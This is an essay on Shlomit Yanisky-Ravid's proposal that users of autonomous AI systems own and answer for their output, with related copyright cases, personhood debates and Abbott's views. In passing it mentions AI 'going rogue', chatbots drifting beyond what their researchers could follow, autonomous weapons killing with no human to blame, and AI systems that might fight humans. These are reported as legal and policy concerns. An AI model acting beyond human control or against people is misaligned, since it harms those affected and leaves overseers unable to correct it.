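# Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid on who is responsible for what autonomous AI systems do

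## Who Yanisky-Ravid is and the problem she set out to solve

Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid is a law professor who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects intellectual property law (copyright, patents and trademarks). Her main proposal is that when an AI system produces something without close human direction, the person, firm or public body that uses the system and benefits from it should own the result and answer for any damage it does. She set this out in *Generating Rembrandt* (2017), a *Michigan State Law Review* article mostly about machine-made art, though she hoped it would also inform the law on driverless cars, weapons and drugs. She calls whoever operates the AI system the "user" (recent laws often say "deployer"). She uses "accountability" broadly to mean having to answer for what the system produces, from copyright infringement to physical damage.

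### Posts and publications

Her full-time post is in Israel, where Ono Academic College lists her as an associate professor of law. She has also been a visiting professor at Fordham University School of Law in New York since 2012 and a fellow of Yale Law School's Information Society Project, a research centre, since 2011. The American Law Institute's profile of her lists the same three posts, but neither that profile nor Ono's is dated. In November 2026, Fordham's overview of its technology teaching, *Law and Technology*, still included the AI and blockchain course she is known for there, but it didn't name a teacher. She had stopped leading Fordham's research project on intellectual property and AI by 2023, according to a speaker biography from Cyber Week, a conference in Tel Aviv.

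*Generating Rembrandt* remains the fullest statement of her position. The Trademark Reporter's *Artificial Intelligence Issue* (2024) reprinted it, but the text and its views date from 2017. Her other AI articles of the period are narrower:

- With Luis Antonio Velez-Hernandez she asked whether a robot's artwork can count as "original", and favoured a more formal and objective test.
- With Xiaoqiong (Jackie) Liu she argued in 2018 that inventions made by AI systems should not be patentable.
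- "Equality and Privacy by Design" (2019) traces bias in AI systems mainly to their training data and proposes a model of data transparency.
- "From the Myth of Babel to Google Translate" deals, among other things, with biased and discriminatory results.
- With Regina Jin she returned to patents in 2020.

She has since taken her views to court. The US Copyright Office refused to register a picture for which Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had named his AI system as the author. In the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the law professor Ryan Abbott argued Thaler's appeal and Yanisky-Ravid supported it as an amicus, an outsider who submits arguments to the judges. Thaler lost. In October 2025 Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues backed his request for a Supreme Court hearing in their *Brief of Amici Curiae*. Marshall Gerstein, the law firm that filed the brief, says it offers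 a framework for "assigning authorship and accountability" for AI-generated works, two issues she had linked in 2017. The US government opposed a hearing, according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Urges Supreme Court to Deny Cert in Thaler's Latest Bid* (2026).

### The legal terms

Copyright gives its owner the exclusive rights to copy, adapt, distribute and publicly show a creative work. Doing any of these things without permission is infringement, and the owner may sue. In the United States, the rights arise automatically once an author puts an original work with at least a little creativity into some lasting form. The author is normally whoever made the work, but an employer counts as the author of what its employees create in their jobs.

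Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Much of accident law rests on negligence, where the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim must still connect the harm to the defendant's product or activity, but the defendant is liable even if they took reasonable care. Yanisky-Ravid cites the law professor David Vladeck, who in 2014 proposed strict liability for driverless cars that would not depend on any notion of fault.

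Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Humans have it, and so do companies, which can own property, sign contracts and face criminal charges. Animals do not. When a monkey on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi photographed itself with a camera belonging to David Slater, a nature photographer, an animal-rights group sued in the United States to claim the copyright for the monkey. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the monkey could not own it. Similarly, an AI system cannot own property or owe money, so a court that found one "responsible" could not make it pay compensation.

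### The Next Rembrandt

The Next Rembrandt is a portrait in the style of the Dutch painter, unveiled in 2016 by a project that the bank ING backed. Engineers, historians and art experts wanted to find out whether software could produce a new physical painting that looked like a genuine Rembrandt. Yanisky-Ravid recounts that the project analysed about 350 of his paintings and collected more than 150 gigabytes of digital graphics. The software studied his use of geometry, composition and materials, while a facial-recognition algorithm identified the patterns he most often used to paint human features. The software then used these patterns to generate new features for a face that Rembrandt never painted. The graphics also supplied instructions for texture and layers of paint, so that the portrait's surface would resemble that of an old master's painting.

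To work out who owns the picture, she tests it against the requirements of US copyright and gets a mixed result. It is a physical object, so it exists in lasting form. It is probably original too, since it copies Rembrandt's style but no particular painting, and American law does not generally treat copying a style as infringement. Creativity is harder to establish. In *Feist*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court denied protection to a list of facts arranged in an obvious way, and Yanisky-Ravid doubts that the judges' idea of creativity would cover a machine that does not understand what it paints.

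In 2017 the Copyright Office already required a human author, although the statute does not plainly say so. Courts had protected a book that its publishers attributed to celestial beings, but only because people had selected and arranged the revelations. A portrait generated by software might be protected for the same reason if the team's choices counted as creative. But it is unclear whose choices would count, since programmers wrote the code, other people supplied and prepared the images, and a bank paid for the project. Yanisky-Ravid bases her Multiplayer Model on these many contributors, none of whom she considers the main contributor to the output.

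She also asks who pays if the work infringes someone's rights. The Next Rembrandt is an easy case because Rembrandt's paintings have long been free for anyone to copy. Suppose instead that a firm trains a similar system on a living painter's work, and the system produces a canvas very close to one of hers. American copyright law does not require the painter to prove that anyone meant to copy, but she does have to say who did the copying. The programmers never saw the system's canvas before it appeared, and the firm may only have asked for a portrait.

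### What she thinks is different about AI

Yanisky-Ravid begins with how the software works. Older "expert systems" followed rules that programmers had written, and she treats them as tools, much like a typewriter. She is interested in neural networks, software loosely modelled on the brain. Engineers give the network many examples with the correct answers attached, such as pictures of dogs labelled as dogs. The network breaks the data into tiny signals and finds patterns in them without being told where to look. As it receives more data, its performance improves and the patterns can change. The engineers have a working system, but they did not choose its internal patterns and may not understand them.

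From this account she draws ten features of AI systems: creativity, autonomy, unpredictable results, the collection of outside data, learning, evolution, rationality, efficiency, "free choice" among alternatives, and the pursuit of goals. A system may have only some of them, and she concedes that they overlap. Her 2018 patent article has eight features and no longer lists learning and goals separately. The difference matters little to her legal argument. Some features, such as rationality and efficiency, also describe a pocket calculator, and the argument relies mainly on autonomy, unpredictability and continued change after release.

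Yanisky-Ravid calls a system autonomous if it can carry out a high-level task without outside intervention. Her example is e-David, a painting robot from the University of Konstanz with an arm, five brushes and a camera. It photographs its surroundings, paints from the photographs, and adjusts its strokes as the picture develops. If no person decides on a stroke, it is harder to call anyone its author or to blame anyone for it. Later in the same article, however, she weakens the example by classing e-David as a "quasi-AI" system whose makers had to program its creative abilities directly. She also says that its works are probably copyrightable because humans supply feedback or set the goal. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, and some of the systems she could cite in 2017 had little of it.

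Unpredictability means that even the programmers cannot tell in advance what the system will produce. Some algorithms use random input, and the patterns a network finds may be unknown to the people who trained it. This matters for negligence because courts commonly ask what harm a careful person would have foreseen. But people can sometimes foresee a type of output even when they cannot predict a particular one. The owner of an art generator can easily foresee that it may eventually produce a picture too close to someone else's, even without knowing which picture will come next, and a court could reasonably expect the owner to take precautions.

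The third feature is continued change. Yanisky-Ravid describes systems that take in new data after their programmers have finished, find new patterns and alter their results. A system that causes harm after two years of use may then differ from the one its developer sold, and the developer can say that the fault arose later, in someone else's hands. How far this holds depends on the product. Many language models do not retrain themselves on each conversation. Their behaviour changes with the documents and tools that users connect to them, and with updates after release, which the developer itself makes.

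She was writing about the systems of 2017, when a robot that chose its own brushstrokes was a striking case. The kind of autonomy she described is much more common in late 2026. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through long series of actions, now write and run software, operate other programs and work for hours with little supervision. Law schools are discussing their failures too. Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) covers a November forum on how government should respond to the Hugging Face cyberattack, named after a company that hosts AI models.

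### The accountability gap

The accountability gap arises when an AI system causes harm and no person or firm can be held responsible. Yanisky-Ravid models it on an argument about autonomous weapons by Rebecca Crootof, another law professor. Crootof argued that such a weapon may select a target independently and unpredictably, and so could commit a mass killing that no individual's recklessness explains. Yanisky-Ravid applies this reasoning to art, arguing that a system might infringe a copyright or produce a counterfeit "independently, with no human to blame". Her argument reflects a broader fear of losing control of AI, including control over several systems that act together. She cites press reports that two Facebook chatbots, which researchers had set to bargain with each other, drifted into an exchange the researchers could not follow. The episode is decent evidence of unpredictability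 but weak evidence of lost control, since the researchers could switch the programs off.

Her argument for the gap is mostly conceptual. The article does cite a ruling on injury by a machine, *O'Brien v. Intuitive Surgical*, in which a federal court in Illinois ruled for the maker of a surgical robot in 2011 without a full trial. But a surgeon controls that kind of robot, so we can learn little from the ruling about a machine acting on its own. She does establish that fault becomes hard to locate when many people build a system and none of them chooses its output. Someone may still be at fault, though, because somebody decided to switch the system on and use its products, and a victim could argue that this decision was careless.

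### Two premises about ownership and machines

Yanisky-Ravid borrows from property theory to close the gap. As she reads them, Hanoch Dagan and Michael Heller hold that ownership is more than a right to keep other people out. An owner must also use the property with consideration for others, who may even have some claim to enjoy it. She extends this to intellectual property, so that whoever benefits from owning an AI system's output must also answer for it. The person who collects royalties on a painting, for example, would also face any infringement suit over it.

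That argument is partly fair, but it needs more support than she gives it here. Dagan and Heller's point is about how owners should treat others, and it does not by itself make an owner liable for every harm connected with the property. Someone can also profit from an AI system's work without owning any copyright in it. If the law recognises no copyright in a machine-made picture, there is no copyright owner to bear the duty. Yanisky-Ravid sees this difficulty, so she wants legislation to make such works copyrightable.

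Her other premise comes from Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor. He calls the behaviour of robots and AI systems "emergent", meaning that it may go beyond what humans planned or expected. He asks how the law should divide rights and responsibilities among people when a machine makes an artwork or injures someone, and he warns against imagining a little person inside the machine with good or bad intentions. Balkin thinks the important relationship is between the people who use the technology and the people it affects, so the "laws of robotics" should bind humans and their organisations. Operators would owe good faith and fair dealing to their customers, and businesses would have duties to the wider public.

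Yanisky-Ravid accepts Balkin's conclusion more readily than his warnings. He cautioned against treating a technology's current features as essential before looking at how society uses it, but she bases much of her argument on a list of features. She also describes AI systems as creative and capable of free choice, which comes close to imagining a little person inside the machine. Still, they agree that the machine may behave in ways nobody planned and that the law should address the people who put it to work. Her own proposal was to treat the AI system as the user's creative employee or contractor, so that the user would own what it made and be responsible for it.

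## Why she makes the user responsible

Yanisky-Ravid settles on the user largely by elimination. She argues that nobody who helps to build or run an AI system is the author of its output, and she rules out the system itself because it cannot sue, sell licences or respond to incentives. She then borrows a rule about employees from copyright law to make the user both the owner of the output and responsible for it.

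### The Multiplayer Model

In the article that The Trademark Reporter reprinted, the Multiplayer Model starts from eight candidates for owning the output and answering for it:

- the programmers, who write the software
- the trainers or data providers, who supply the examples it learns from and may do most to shape how it works
- the feedback providers, who tell the system which results are right, or pick the best of many meaningless ones
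- the owner of the system, whether a company or someone who bought it
- the operator, who switches it on
- the buyer of the product
- the government, by default or on the public's behalf
- the public, if the output belongs to nobody and anyone may copy it

One party can fill several of these roles, and several parties could own a work jointly. Her objection to all eight is that the system works autonomously and unpredictably, so no one's contribution leads directly to a particular picture, and that with so many contributors, none is the main one. She adds that data and feedback providers are not authors, however much the system depends on them. She offers almost no specific argument against the owner, the operator or the buyer before turning to the programmer as the only serious candidate left.

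Yanisky-Ravid rejects the operator but later chooses the user, and the two are hard to tell apart. She defines the user as the firm, person or other legal entity "operating the AI system". Her positions are consistent only if she is rejecting the operator as an author. The operator would then have no direct claim as the maker of the work, but could have an indirect one as the maker's employer. So her case for the user depends on the comparison with employment.

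Issues in Science and Technology's *Generative AI Is a Crisis for Copyright Law* describes a similar difficulty. When a system produces an image of Mickey Mouse, a court has to decide whether the copying began with the researchers who gathered the data, the company that trained the model or the user who typed the prompt. But a victim may still have someone to sue when many parties contributed to a product. An injured driver, for example, can sue a car's manufacturer even though hundreds of suppliers contributed to the car.

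### Programmers and the piano example

Yanisky-Ravid concentrates on the programmers because she thinks existing law favours them. A US commission concluded in 1978 that a computer was an inert instrument, like a camera or typewriter. Under the British copyright statute of 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary" for its creation. That wording fits a user at least as well as a programmer, and by 2025 she was citing the statute in favour of protecting AI output.

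She argues against choosing the programmers over the user, first because the system is unpredictable and keeps changing. The programmers have also already been rewarded, since they or their employers hold the copyright in the code. She considers the argument that a program's output is a "derivative work", meaning an adaptation of the code that would belong to the code's owner, but finds it less convincing when the system produces most of the output by itself.

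She uses the example of a piano to separate rights in a tool from rights in what people make with it. A designs the piano, B manufactures it, C owns it, and Z plays a new melody on it. A and B may have rights in the instrument, but they do not own the melody. Likewise, copyright in an AI program does not automatically extend to the pictures it generates.

The example is a good argument against holding the programmers responsible, but it does not show that the user is responsible. Z is a pianist who chooses the notes, but an autonomous AI system makes such choices itself, and its user is closer to someone who asked for a tune. Yanisky-Ravid writes that the owner of a work is the entity that generated it, which would make the AI system the owner if she meant it literally. The comparison is also weaker for blame than for ownership. A piano contains no tunes, so its manufacturer has no part in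 a plagiarised one, whereas a music generator may reproduce a song from its training data with little help from the user.

### Work made for hire

The work-made-for-hire exception lets an employer count as the author. Under section 101 of the Copyright Act, it covers anything an employee prepares within the scope of the job, such as a staff journalist's article for a newspaper. It also covers a commissioned work if the parties sign a written agreement that the work is made for hire and it falls into one of nine categories: contributions to collective works, parts of films or other audiovisual works, translations, supplementary works, compilations, instructional texts, tests, answer material for tests, and atlases.

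Under section 201, the employer or commissioning party is "considered the author" of a work made for hire and owns all the rights, unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. The copyright lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends sooner, instead of the usual term of the author's life plus 70 years.

The Supreme Court explained who counts as an employee in *CCNV v. Reid* (1989), a dispute between a charity for homeless people and the sculptor it had commissioned. The Court applied the general law of agency, which governs when one person acts for another. Yanisky-Ravid groups the relevant factors under three headings:

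- control over the work, including who decides how it is done and who provides the means
- control over the worker, including working time and further assignments
- the employer's status and conduct, including whether it is in the business of producing such works and whether it provides benefits

The Court did not say which factors must be present. It found that the sculptor was an independent contractor, so commissioning the statue did not by itself make the charity its author.

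Yanisky-Ravid calls her extension of this rule to machines the AI work-made-for-hire model. She does not apply the agency factors to a machine one by one. Some fit easily, since a user can supply the equipment and assign a new task at any hour, but an AI system has no working conditions or benefits. She also compares an autonomous system to an independent contractor, but a contractor's work has to fall into one of the nine categories, and the contractor has to sign an agreement. Software cannot sign anything, and an ordinary painting fits none of the categories. She therefore wants to add a tenth category for AI output.

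The work-made-for-hire doctrine also gives her less support on accountability than she needs. She writes that the employer takes responsibility for the creator's infringements and for harm that the work causes. But sections 101 and 201 of the Copyright Act are about authorship and ownership, and they do not make an employer liable for anything. In The Trademark Reporter's reprint, her footnote to the claim about employers cites two sections of the Patent Act on what counts as a patentable invention and an article about employee inventors. Employers are often liable for infringement by their staff, but under vicarious liability, which applies whether or not they own the work.

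### Why the user is the employer

If the AI system is an employee, Yanisky-Ravid says, its employer can vary but in many cases will be the user, who tells the machine what to paint or write. The user may also pay for the machine, its power and its materials, and lose that money if the results do not sell. She thinks that whoever benefits should also be responsible, and that users who expect to pay for infringements will operate their systems more carefully. Treating the user as the employer also has practical advantages, because the user is a known person or firm and a single owner avoids a situation in which many developers can each block the use of a work.

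Others had already proposed giving the rights to users. The law professor Pamela Samuelson argued in 1985 that this was the best practical solution for computer-generated works. Yanisky-Ravid adds responsibility to the rights and extends the idea to systems that act autonomously.

She allows for exceptions. The owner of an AI system can be responsible instead of the user if the owner is better able to control the output, and responsibility can shift to other parties if they caused the damage. States and public bodies that use AI systems are responsible for them as users. The parties can also reassign responsibility by contract, but a contract between a developer and a user would not bind a painter whose work the system copied.

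### ING and The Next Rembrandt

Under this model, the programmers, engineers and art historians behind The Next Rembrandt do not have to divide its copyright among themselves. Yanisky-Ravid treats the bank ING as the project's operator. Once certain legal requirements were met, ING would own the copyright in every portrait the system generated. If a portrait infringed a living artist's rights, ING would be the party to sue.

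Under the requirements for commissioned works, each member of the team would have to sign an agreement, and the portrait would have to fall into one of the nine categories. She suggests that it might be a "compilation" or a "contribution to a collective work", but neither fits a single painting well. Even if everyone signed, ING would have dealt only with the human contributions. Dealing with the system's own contribution would still require the change in the law that she proposes.

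ING is also a convenient choice because she does not have to decide between a separate developer and user. She says in a footnote that one entity included all the players in this project. But ING started the project with the advertising agency J. Walter Thompson, and either could claim to have put the system to work. A more typical case in 2026 would be a small design studio that pays for access to a model on another company's servers. The studio is the user, but the developer chooses the training data, sets the filters and decides when to update the model.

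### Benefit and control

Yanisky-Ravid excuses programmers partly because they cannot predict what the system will produce. But users cannot predict it any better, and they usually know less about how the system works. If unpredictability excuses the programmer, it should excuse the user too. Her case for making the user responsible therefore has to rest on the user's benefit from the system and control over it.

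The user's benefit from the system is a good reason to make the user pay for the harm, rather than an injured stranger who gained nothing. It is a weaker reason to choose the user over the developer, who may collect a fee from every customer. Someone who generates a picture for a birthday card gains very little, while the company behind the service may profit from millions of such pictures.

The user's control is a better argument. The user decides whether to run the system, what to ask for and what to do with the result. The last decision requires no prediction, because the user can inspect a picture before publishing it. In Issues in Science and Technology's *AI and Copyright Law*, a management professor at New York University applies this reasoning to a user who unintentionally generated lyrics resembling a Taylor Swift song. The professor thinks basic checks, such as running plagiarism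 software, would have prevented the infringement. This may be too optimistic, especially for pictures and melodies, since a user may never have come across the original. Still, it is reasonable to expect a firm that sells AI output to check it first.

A law professor at the University of Texas, writing in the same discussion, puts more weight on developers because their design choices affect how often a system infringes. If developers were liable for every infringing output, they would block too many legitimate uses, since they receive only part of the benefit those uses bring to society. The professor would instead hold them to a negligence standard, which requires reasonable precautions in the design. This standard matches the division of control better than Yanisky-Ravid's default does, because a user can stop one infringing picture from being sold, but only the developer can make such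 pictures rarer for everyone.

A user's control also shrinks as the system becomes more autonomous. Someone whose AI agent writes and publishes hundreds of posts overnight has much less chance to prevent harm than someone who reviews each picture. Her argument is therefore weakest for the systems that most interest her. The exception for owners could help, since it moves responsibility to whoever has better control. But many developers keep their models on their own servers, so the exception could apply so often that the user would no longer be responsible by default. She also rejects strict liability for individuals as unjust because AI systems are unpredictable, but does not say whether her own model requires the user to be at fault.

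### The drawbacks she concedes

Yanisky-Ravid acknowledges many of the model's problems. An AI system might create something outside the scope of its "employment", or something that copyright does not cover. In countries such as France, creative employees keep their rights, so the comparison with employment would not give the user ownership there.

She also admits that users may not need much of an incentive. A record company has to find artists, run a studio and pay sound engineers, while the user of a creative AI system "needs only buy the machine" and supply materials. Earlier in the article, she argues that copyright in machines' works brings no benefit, because machines need no encouragement, and makes the works harder for the public to enjoy. That is a strong argument against the ownership her model requires. She answers mainly that ownership gives someone a reason to control the system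 and take responsibility for it.

The model's most serious drawback is that it needs new legislation. An employer cannot take over a copyright that does not exist, and in 2017 it was already doubtful that a work without a human author could have one. Originality is the easier obstacle, because a new portrait that copies no existing picture could pass the formal test that she and Velez-Hernandez favoured, whatever its maker had in mind. The requirement of a human author is harder to get around, and she wants the law to recognise AI output as copyrightable even though no human created it. She concedes that denying copyright would probably take only clarification by the courts.

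### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

The courts provided that clarification in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. In 2019 Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture by an AI system he called the Creativity Machine, with himself as the owner. After the Copyright Office refused, he argued that the picture was a work made for hire. The Office's Review Board rejected this because he had no contract with the machine. In 2023 a federal district court rejected it for a more basic reason, which was that the picture had never qualified for copyright, so there was no copyright to pass to Thaler even if he was the machine's employer.

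The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in March 2025, holding that the Copyright Act, read as a whole, requires a human author. Several of the Act's rules make little sense for a machine. Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and can pass to a surviving spouse or children.

Thaler argued that companies already count as authors when their employees create something. The judges replied that an employer is only "considered the author", which means that a human must first create the work and the law then transfers authorship to the employer. Yanisky-Ravid's model therefore fails as a reading of current law, but not as a proposal for new legislation, and the court said that such policy arguments were for Congress. The court did not decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler himself the author, because he had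 given up that argument at the Copyright Office. People can still register works they make with AI if a human is the author.

Yanisky-Ravid's arguments changed during the case. Yanisky-Ravid, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Brief of Legal Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant*, relied on economic growth, foreign law, the needs of disabled artists and copyright's history of adapting to new technology. They did not give work made for hire its own heading. After Thaler lost, Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues (2025), in *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, told the Supreme Court that work made for hire was a practical answer "already codified into law". This is hard to reconcile with her 2017 view that the model needed new legislation. She and her colleagues also assigned accountability to "end-users or owners", without choosing between them. Thaler's case did not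 require a choice, because he had built, owned and used the machine.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. This left the D.C. Circuit's decision in place, but it was not a ruling on the arguments.

In its January 2025 report on copyrightability, the Copyright Office had also recommended against changing the law. It concluded that, with the tools then available, prompts alone did not give a person enough control over the expressive parts of a work. In their Supreme Court brief, Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues objected that copyright has never required predictability, since it protects improvised jazz and wildlife photographs. This is a fair point about predictability, but a jazz musician still controls the expressive parts of the work by choosing the notes.

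Another of their arguments was weaker. The Office had compared prompting an AI system to commissioning an artist, and they replied that the person who commissions a work would get the copyright under work made for hire. That is true only if the work falls within the nine categories and there is a signed agreement. In *CCNV v. Reid*, the charity had commissioned a sculpture, and the rule did not give it the copyright.

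### When nobody owns the output

Under current US law, a picture that an AI system creates without enough human input has no copyright owner. The duty Yanisky-Ravid proposes depends on ownership, so nobody would have it for such a picture, even though she meant her model for fully autonomous output. If a person contributed enough to be the author, the picture has an owner, but then that person can be held responsible as the author and her model is hardly needed.

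New legislation might not fully solve the problem, because Section 103 of the Copyright Act denies protection to any part of a work that unlawfully uses copyrighted material. Unless Congress changed that rule too, a user would not own the infringing part of a picture, even though someone needs to answer for that part.

Users can be responsible for what an AI system produces without owning it, so a painter whose work the system copied may still have someone to sue. Copyright infringement consists of acts such as copying and selling, and a gallery that sells infringing prints can be liable whether or not it owns any rights in them. Lawmakers could also place a duty directly on whoever operates an AI system and benefits from it. That duty would cover cases where there is no creative work to own, such as a driverless car hitting someone.

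## Legal personhood for AI and Ryan Abbott's alternative

If the law made an AI system a legal person, a court could hold the system itself responsible. Yanisky-Ravid rejects legal personhood for AI after describing two arguments for it, one based on the traits that AI systems share with humans and the other on a comparison with companies. She counts Ryan Abbott among the scholars who would give rights to machines, but he actually wants patents to name AI systems as inventors while a human or a firm owns the patents.

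### Two routes to personhood

The first argument is that a system that learns, decides and creates by itself is enough like a human to hold rights and duties. Some versions also appeal to consciousness. Yanisky-Ravid cites the engineer Igor Aleksander, who suggested more than a dozen principles of artificial consciousness, including self-awareness, prediction, will and emotion. She also describes computationalism, which holds that the brain is essentially a computer. On this view, a machine could have a model of itself and use it to answer questions about how it interacts with the world, as a person does.

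Some of her evidence supports the opposite view. She quotes a theory that a computer with the same circuitry as the brain would be conscious, but the same passage says that digital simulations would not be, and today's AI systems run on ordinary digital hardware. Consciousness is also a poor guide to who counts as a legal person, since the law counts companies but not animals.

The comparison with companies is therefore the more serious argument. If a company can have rights and duties without a mind or body, perhaps an AI system can too. It might then pay tax, face criminal charges and own the copyright in the pictures it makes.

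Among the supporters of AI personhood, Yanisky-Ravid names Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who wrote *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), and John Frank Weaver, who wrote *Robots Are People Too* (2014). Chopra and White are closer to her own position than this suggests, because much of their book applies the law of agency to software, so that an operator is bound by the deals its software makes. They treat personhood as a possible later step.

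For criminal law, she cites Gabriel Hallevy's *When Robots Kill* (2013), which describes three ways to prosecute a crime involving an AI system. A prosecutor could treat the machine as someone's innocent instrument, charge a programmer or user with an offence they should have foreseen, or charge the machine itself. Only the third requires the machine to have duties of its own.

### Her replies

Yanisky-Ravid first replies that copyright would be wasted on machines, which need no encouragement to create. This works against the argument from human traits, because machines lack the trait of wanting a reward, but not against the comparison with companies. A film studio has no desires either, but its copyrights influence the people who invest in it and run it. Rights held by an AI system could influence its investors in the same way.

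She next replies that an AI system cannot enforce its rights, because it can neither sue anyone for copying its work nor transfer the rights to someone who could. But this does not rule out making it a legal person, since a company also needs directors, employees and lawyers to act for it. Legislators could appoint a human representative for an AI system, much as a guardian manages a child's property.

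She also imagines machines enforcing their rights without a court by issuing electronic licences and deleting copies that breach them. She thinks this is technically feasible but expects humans would lose their control over property. Her best reply is that giving machines copyright would leave humans "out of control". A company's directors owe it duties, and its shareholders can usually replace them. Nobody would have that power over an AI system that owned its own property and made its own decisions. If human directors could overrule the system, a court could hold them responsible, and making the system a legal person would add little.

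The comparison with companies has another drawback, which Yanisky-Ravid touches on only indirectly. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. If an AI system were a separate legal person, a firm could deploy a risky system, collect most of the profits and leave victims to sue a system that has no money. Yanisky-Ravid says she wants to "unveil" the interests behind AI systems, and personhood could help to hide them.

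She adds that even if AI systems one day qualify for rights and duties, the law should still place these on other parties, such as the users. Her proposal therefore does not depend on predicting what machines will be able to do. But she gives little argument for it, and her point about incentives would no longer hold for a machine that had interests of its own.

### "Electronic persons" and later proposals

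In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots. In the long run, at least the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. This was one option in a non-binding resolution that also mentioned compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Yanisky-Ravid, writing the same year, thought Europe was moving towards recognising robots as autonomous entities, and she cited a draft proposal for a robot tax as one of the best examples. The Parliament rejected the tax when it adopted the resolution, and the robots' owners would have paid it anyway.

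The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against it. They argued that a robot's legal status could not be modelled on a company's, because humans represent and direct a company. This answers the comparison with companies better than Yanisky-Ravid's point about lawsuits does, although it holds only if nobody would appoint humans to direct the robot.

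By October 2020 the Parliament had changed its mind, and said in a resolution on civil liability that AI systems neither had nor needed legal personality. It asked instead for operators of high-risk systems to be strictly liable and required to carry insurance. It defined a "frontend operator" as someone who has a degree of control over the system's risks and who benefits from its operation, which is very close to Yanisky-Ravid's user.

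The idea has since returned in the United States. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for injury, as companies can. Their main aim is to prevent conflict, because they think a capable system with goals unlike ours would have less reason to fight humans if it could trade with them. If a system owned property, its victims could also seek compensation from that property.

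If an AI system became a legal person, someone else would have to supply its first assets. In *Robot, Inc.* (2019), the German law professor Gerhard Wagner discussed requiring a robot to have minimum assets or liability insurance. The manufacturer or user would probably have to pay for either. Lawmakers can also require insurance without making the machine a legal person. If a system carried $1 million of insurance and caused $10 million of damage, its victims would be $9 million short unless a human or firm was also liable.

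Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 in a law that also covers animals, objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting AI personhood. These laws prevent AI from being a defendant but don't assign responsibility to anyone else. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025, House Bill 469, would both deny AI systems personhood and make the people and firms behind them responsible for the harm the systems cause.

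### Abbott on inventors

Abbott is a law professor, physician and patent attorney who argued Thaler's copyright appeal. His position is easy to misread because he treats inventorship, ownership and liability separately. If no human meets the legal test for an inventor, he would name the AI system as the inventor and give the patent to the system's owner. If an AI system injures someone, he would generally have its manufacturer or another supplier compensate them.

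Abbott (2016) argued in *I Think, Therefore I Invent* that computers had been producing patentable inventions for decades. One of his examples is an improved controller, a device that keeps a machine or process at a chosen setting. It was designed by the computer scientist John Koza's software, which imitated evolution by generating designs, measuring how well each performed, and mutating and recombining them. Koza supplied information about basic components and specified the result he wanted, but he provided no database of expert knowledge. The US Patent Office granted the patent in 2005. It listed three human inventors because Koza's lawyer had advised the team to consider themselves the inventors.

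The example depends heavily on Koza's own account, and he did specify the result he wanted. But in American patent law, specifying a goal is not usually enough to make someone an inventor. An inventor has to form a definite idea of the complete, working invention, which lawyers call conception. If Koza first saw the design when the program produced it, it is hard to say that he conceived it.

In a comment to the Patent Office, Abbott (2019) said that naming AI systems as inventors would be accurate, would help to show who is entitled to the patent, and would stop people from taking undeserved credit. Abbott does not propose this for the sake of the machines, which would not mind, but because false credit diminishes the achievements of people who invent without such machines.

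Abbott and Yanisky-Ravid agree that intellectual property does not motivate machines. But Abbott argues that patents on AI-generated inventions would still encourage the people who build, own and use inventive AI, and would reward companies for disclosing inventions and bringing them to market. Yanisky-Ravid and Liu opposed such patents in 2018. That position is harder to defend alongside Yanisky-Ravid's own copyright proposal, where she accepts that ownership can encourage the humans around a machine.

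### Her reading of Abbott

In several footnotes, Yanisky-Ravid wrongly says that Abbott wants AI systems to receive the patent rights in their inventions, and in one of these she describes him as "stating that AI systems own the IP rights". In another footnote, she correctly quotes his view that "a computer's owner should be the default assignee of any invention". All of these footnotes cite the same article, and the passages are only a page or two apart.

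The mistake may come from Abbott's remark in his introduction that inventors have ownership rights in their patents, which might seem to imply that a computer inventor would own its patent. But he goes on to say that computers cannot own property and that "computer personhood" is not on the horizon. Abbott (2023) later told a US Senate subcommittee that it would be undesirable for an AI system to be a legal person or own property. Yanisky-Ravid also cites him for the claim that AI systems should answer for their own acts, although the page she cites is about patents.

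Yanisky-Ravid and Abbott hold quite similar views on ownership. Both treat the machine as the actual creator and give the property to a human or firm. Yanisky-Ravid does this by calling the machine the user's employee, and Abbott by naming it as the inventor. Both also reject the programmers as owners. Abbott compares them to an inventor's teachers and parents, who do not share in the patent.

### Owner or user

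Yanisky-Ravid and Abbott disagree about which human or firm should own an AI system's output. Yanisky-Ravid normally chooses the user, while Abbott chooses the system's owner and would turn to the user only if the system has no clear owner, as with some open-source software. Even then, he says, the invention might be free for everyone to use.

Abbott uses IBM's Watson to explain why the machine's owner should get the rights by default. Watson is a question-answering system that IBM let outside developers use while keeping ownership. IBM might restrict access to Watson if users got the rights to every invention, but it would have a reason to let more people use the system if the rights went to IBM. Abbott rejects the developer as the default because a developer would struggle to track inventions made by machines it had already sold. The parties could agree on something else by contract.

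His other argument comes from property law. The owner of a tree owns its fruit, and the owner of a cow owns its calf. Abbott thinks the owner of an inventive machine should likewise own its inventions. But a tree's owner usually tends the tree, while a company that rents out an AI system may know nothing about a particular customer's project. If a drug firm spent months testing a model's suggestions, the model's owner would still hold the patent unless their contract provided otherwise.

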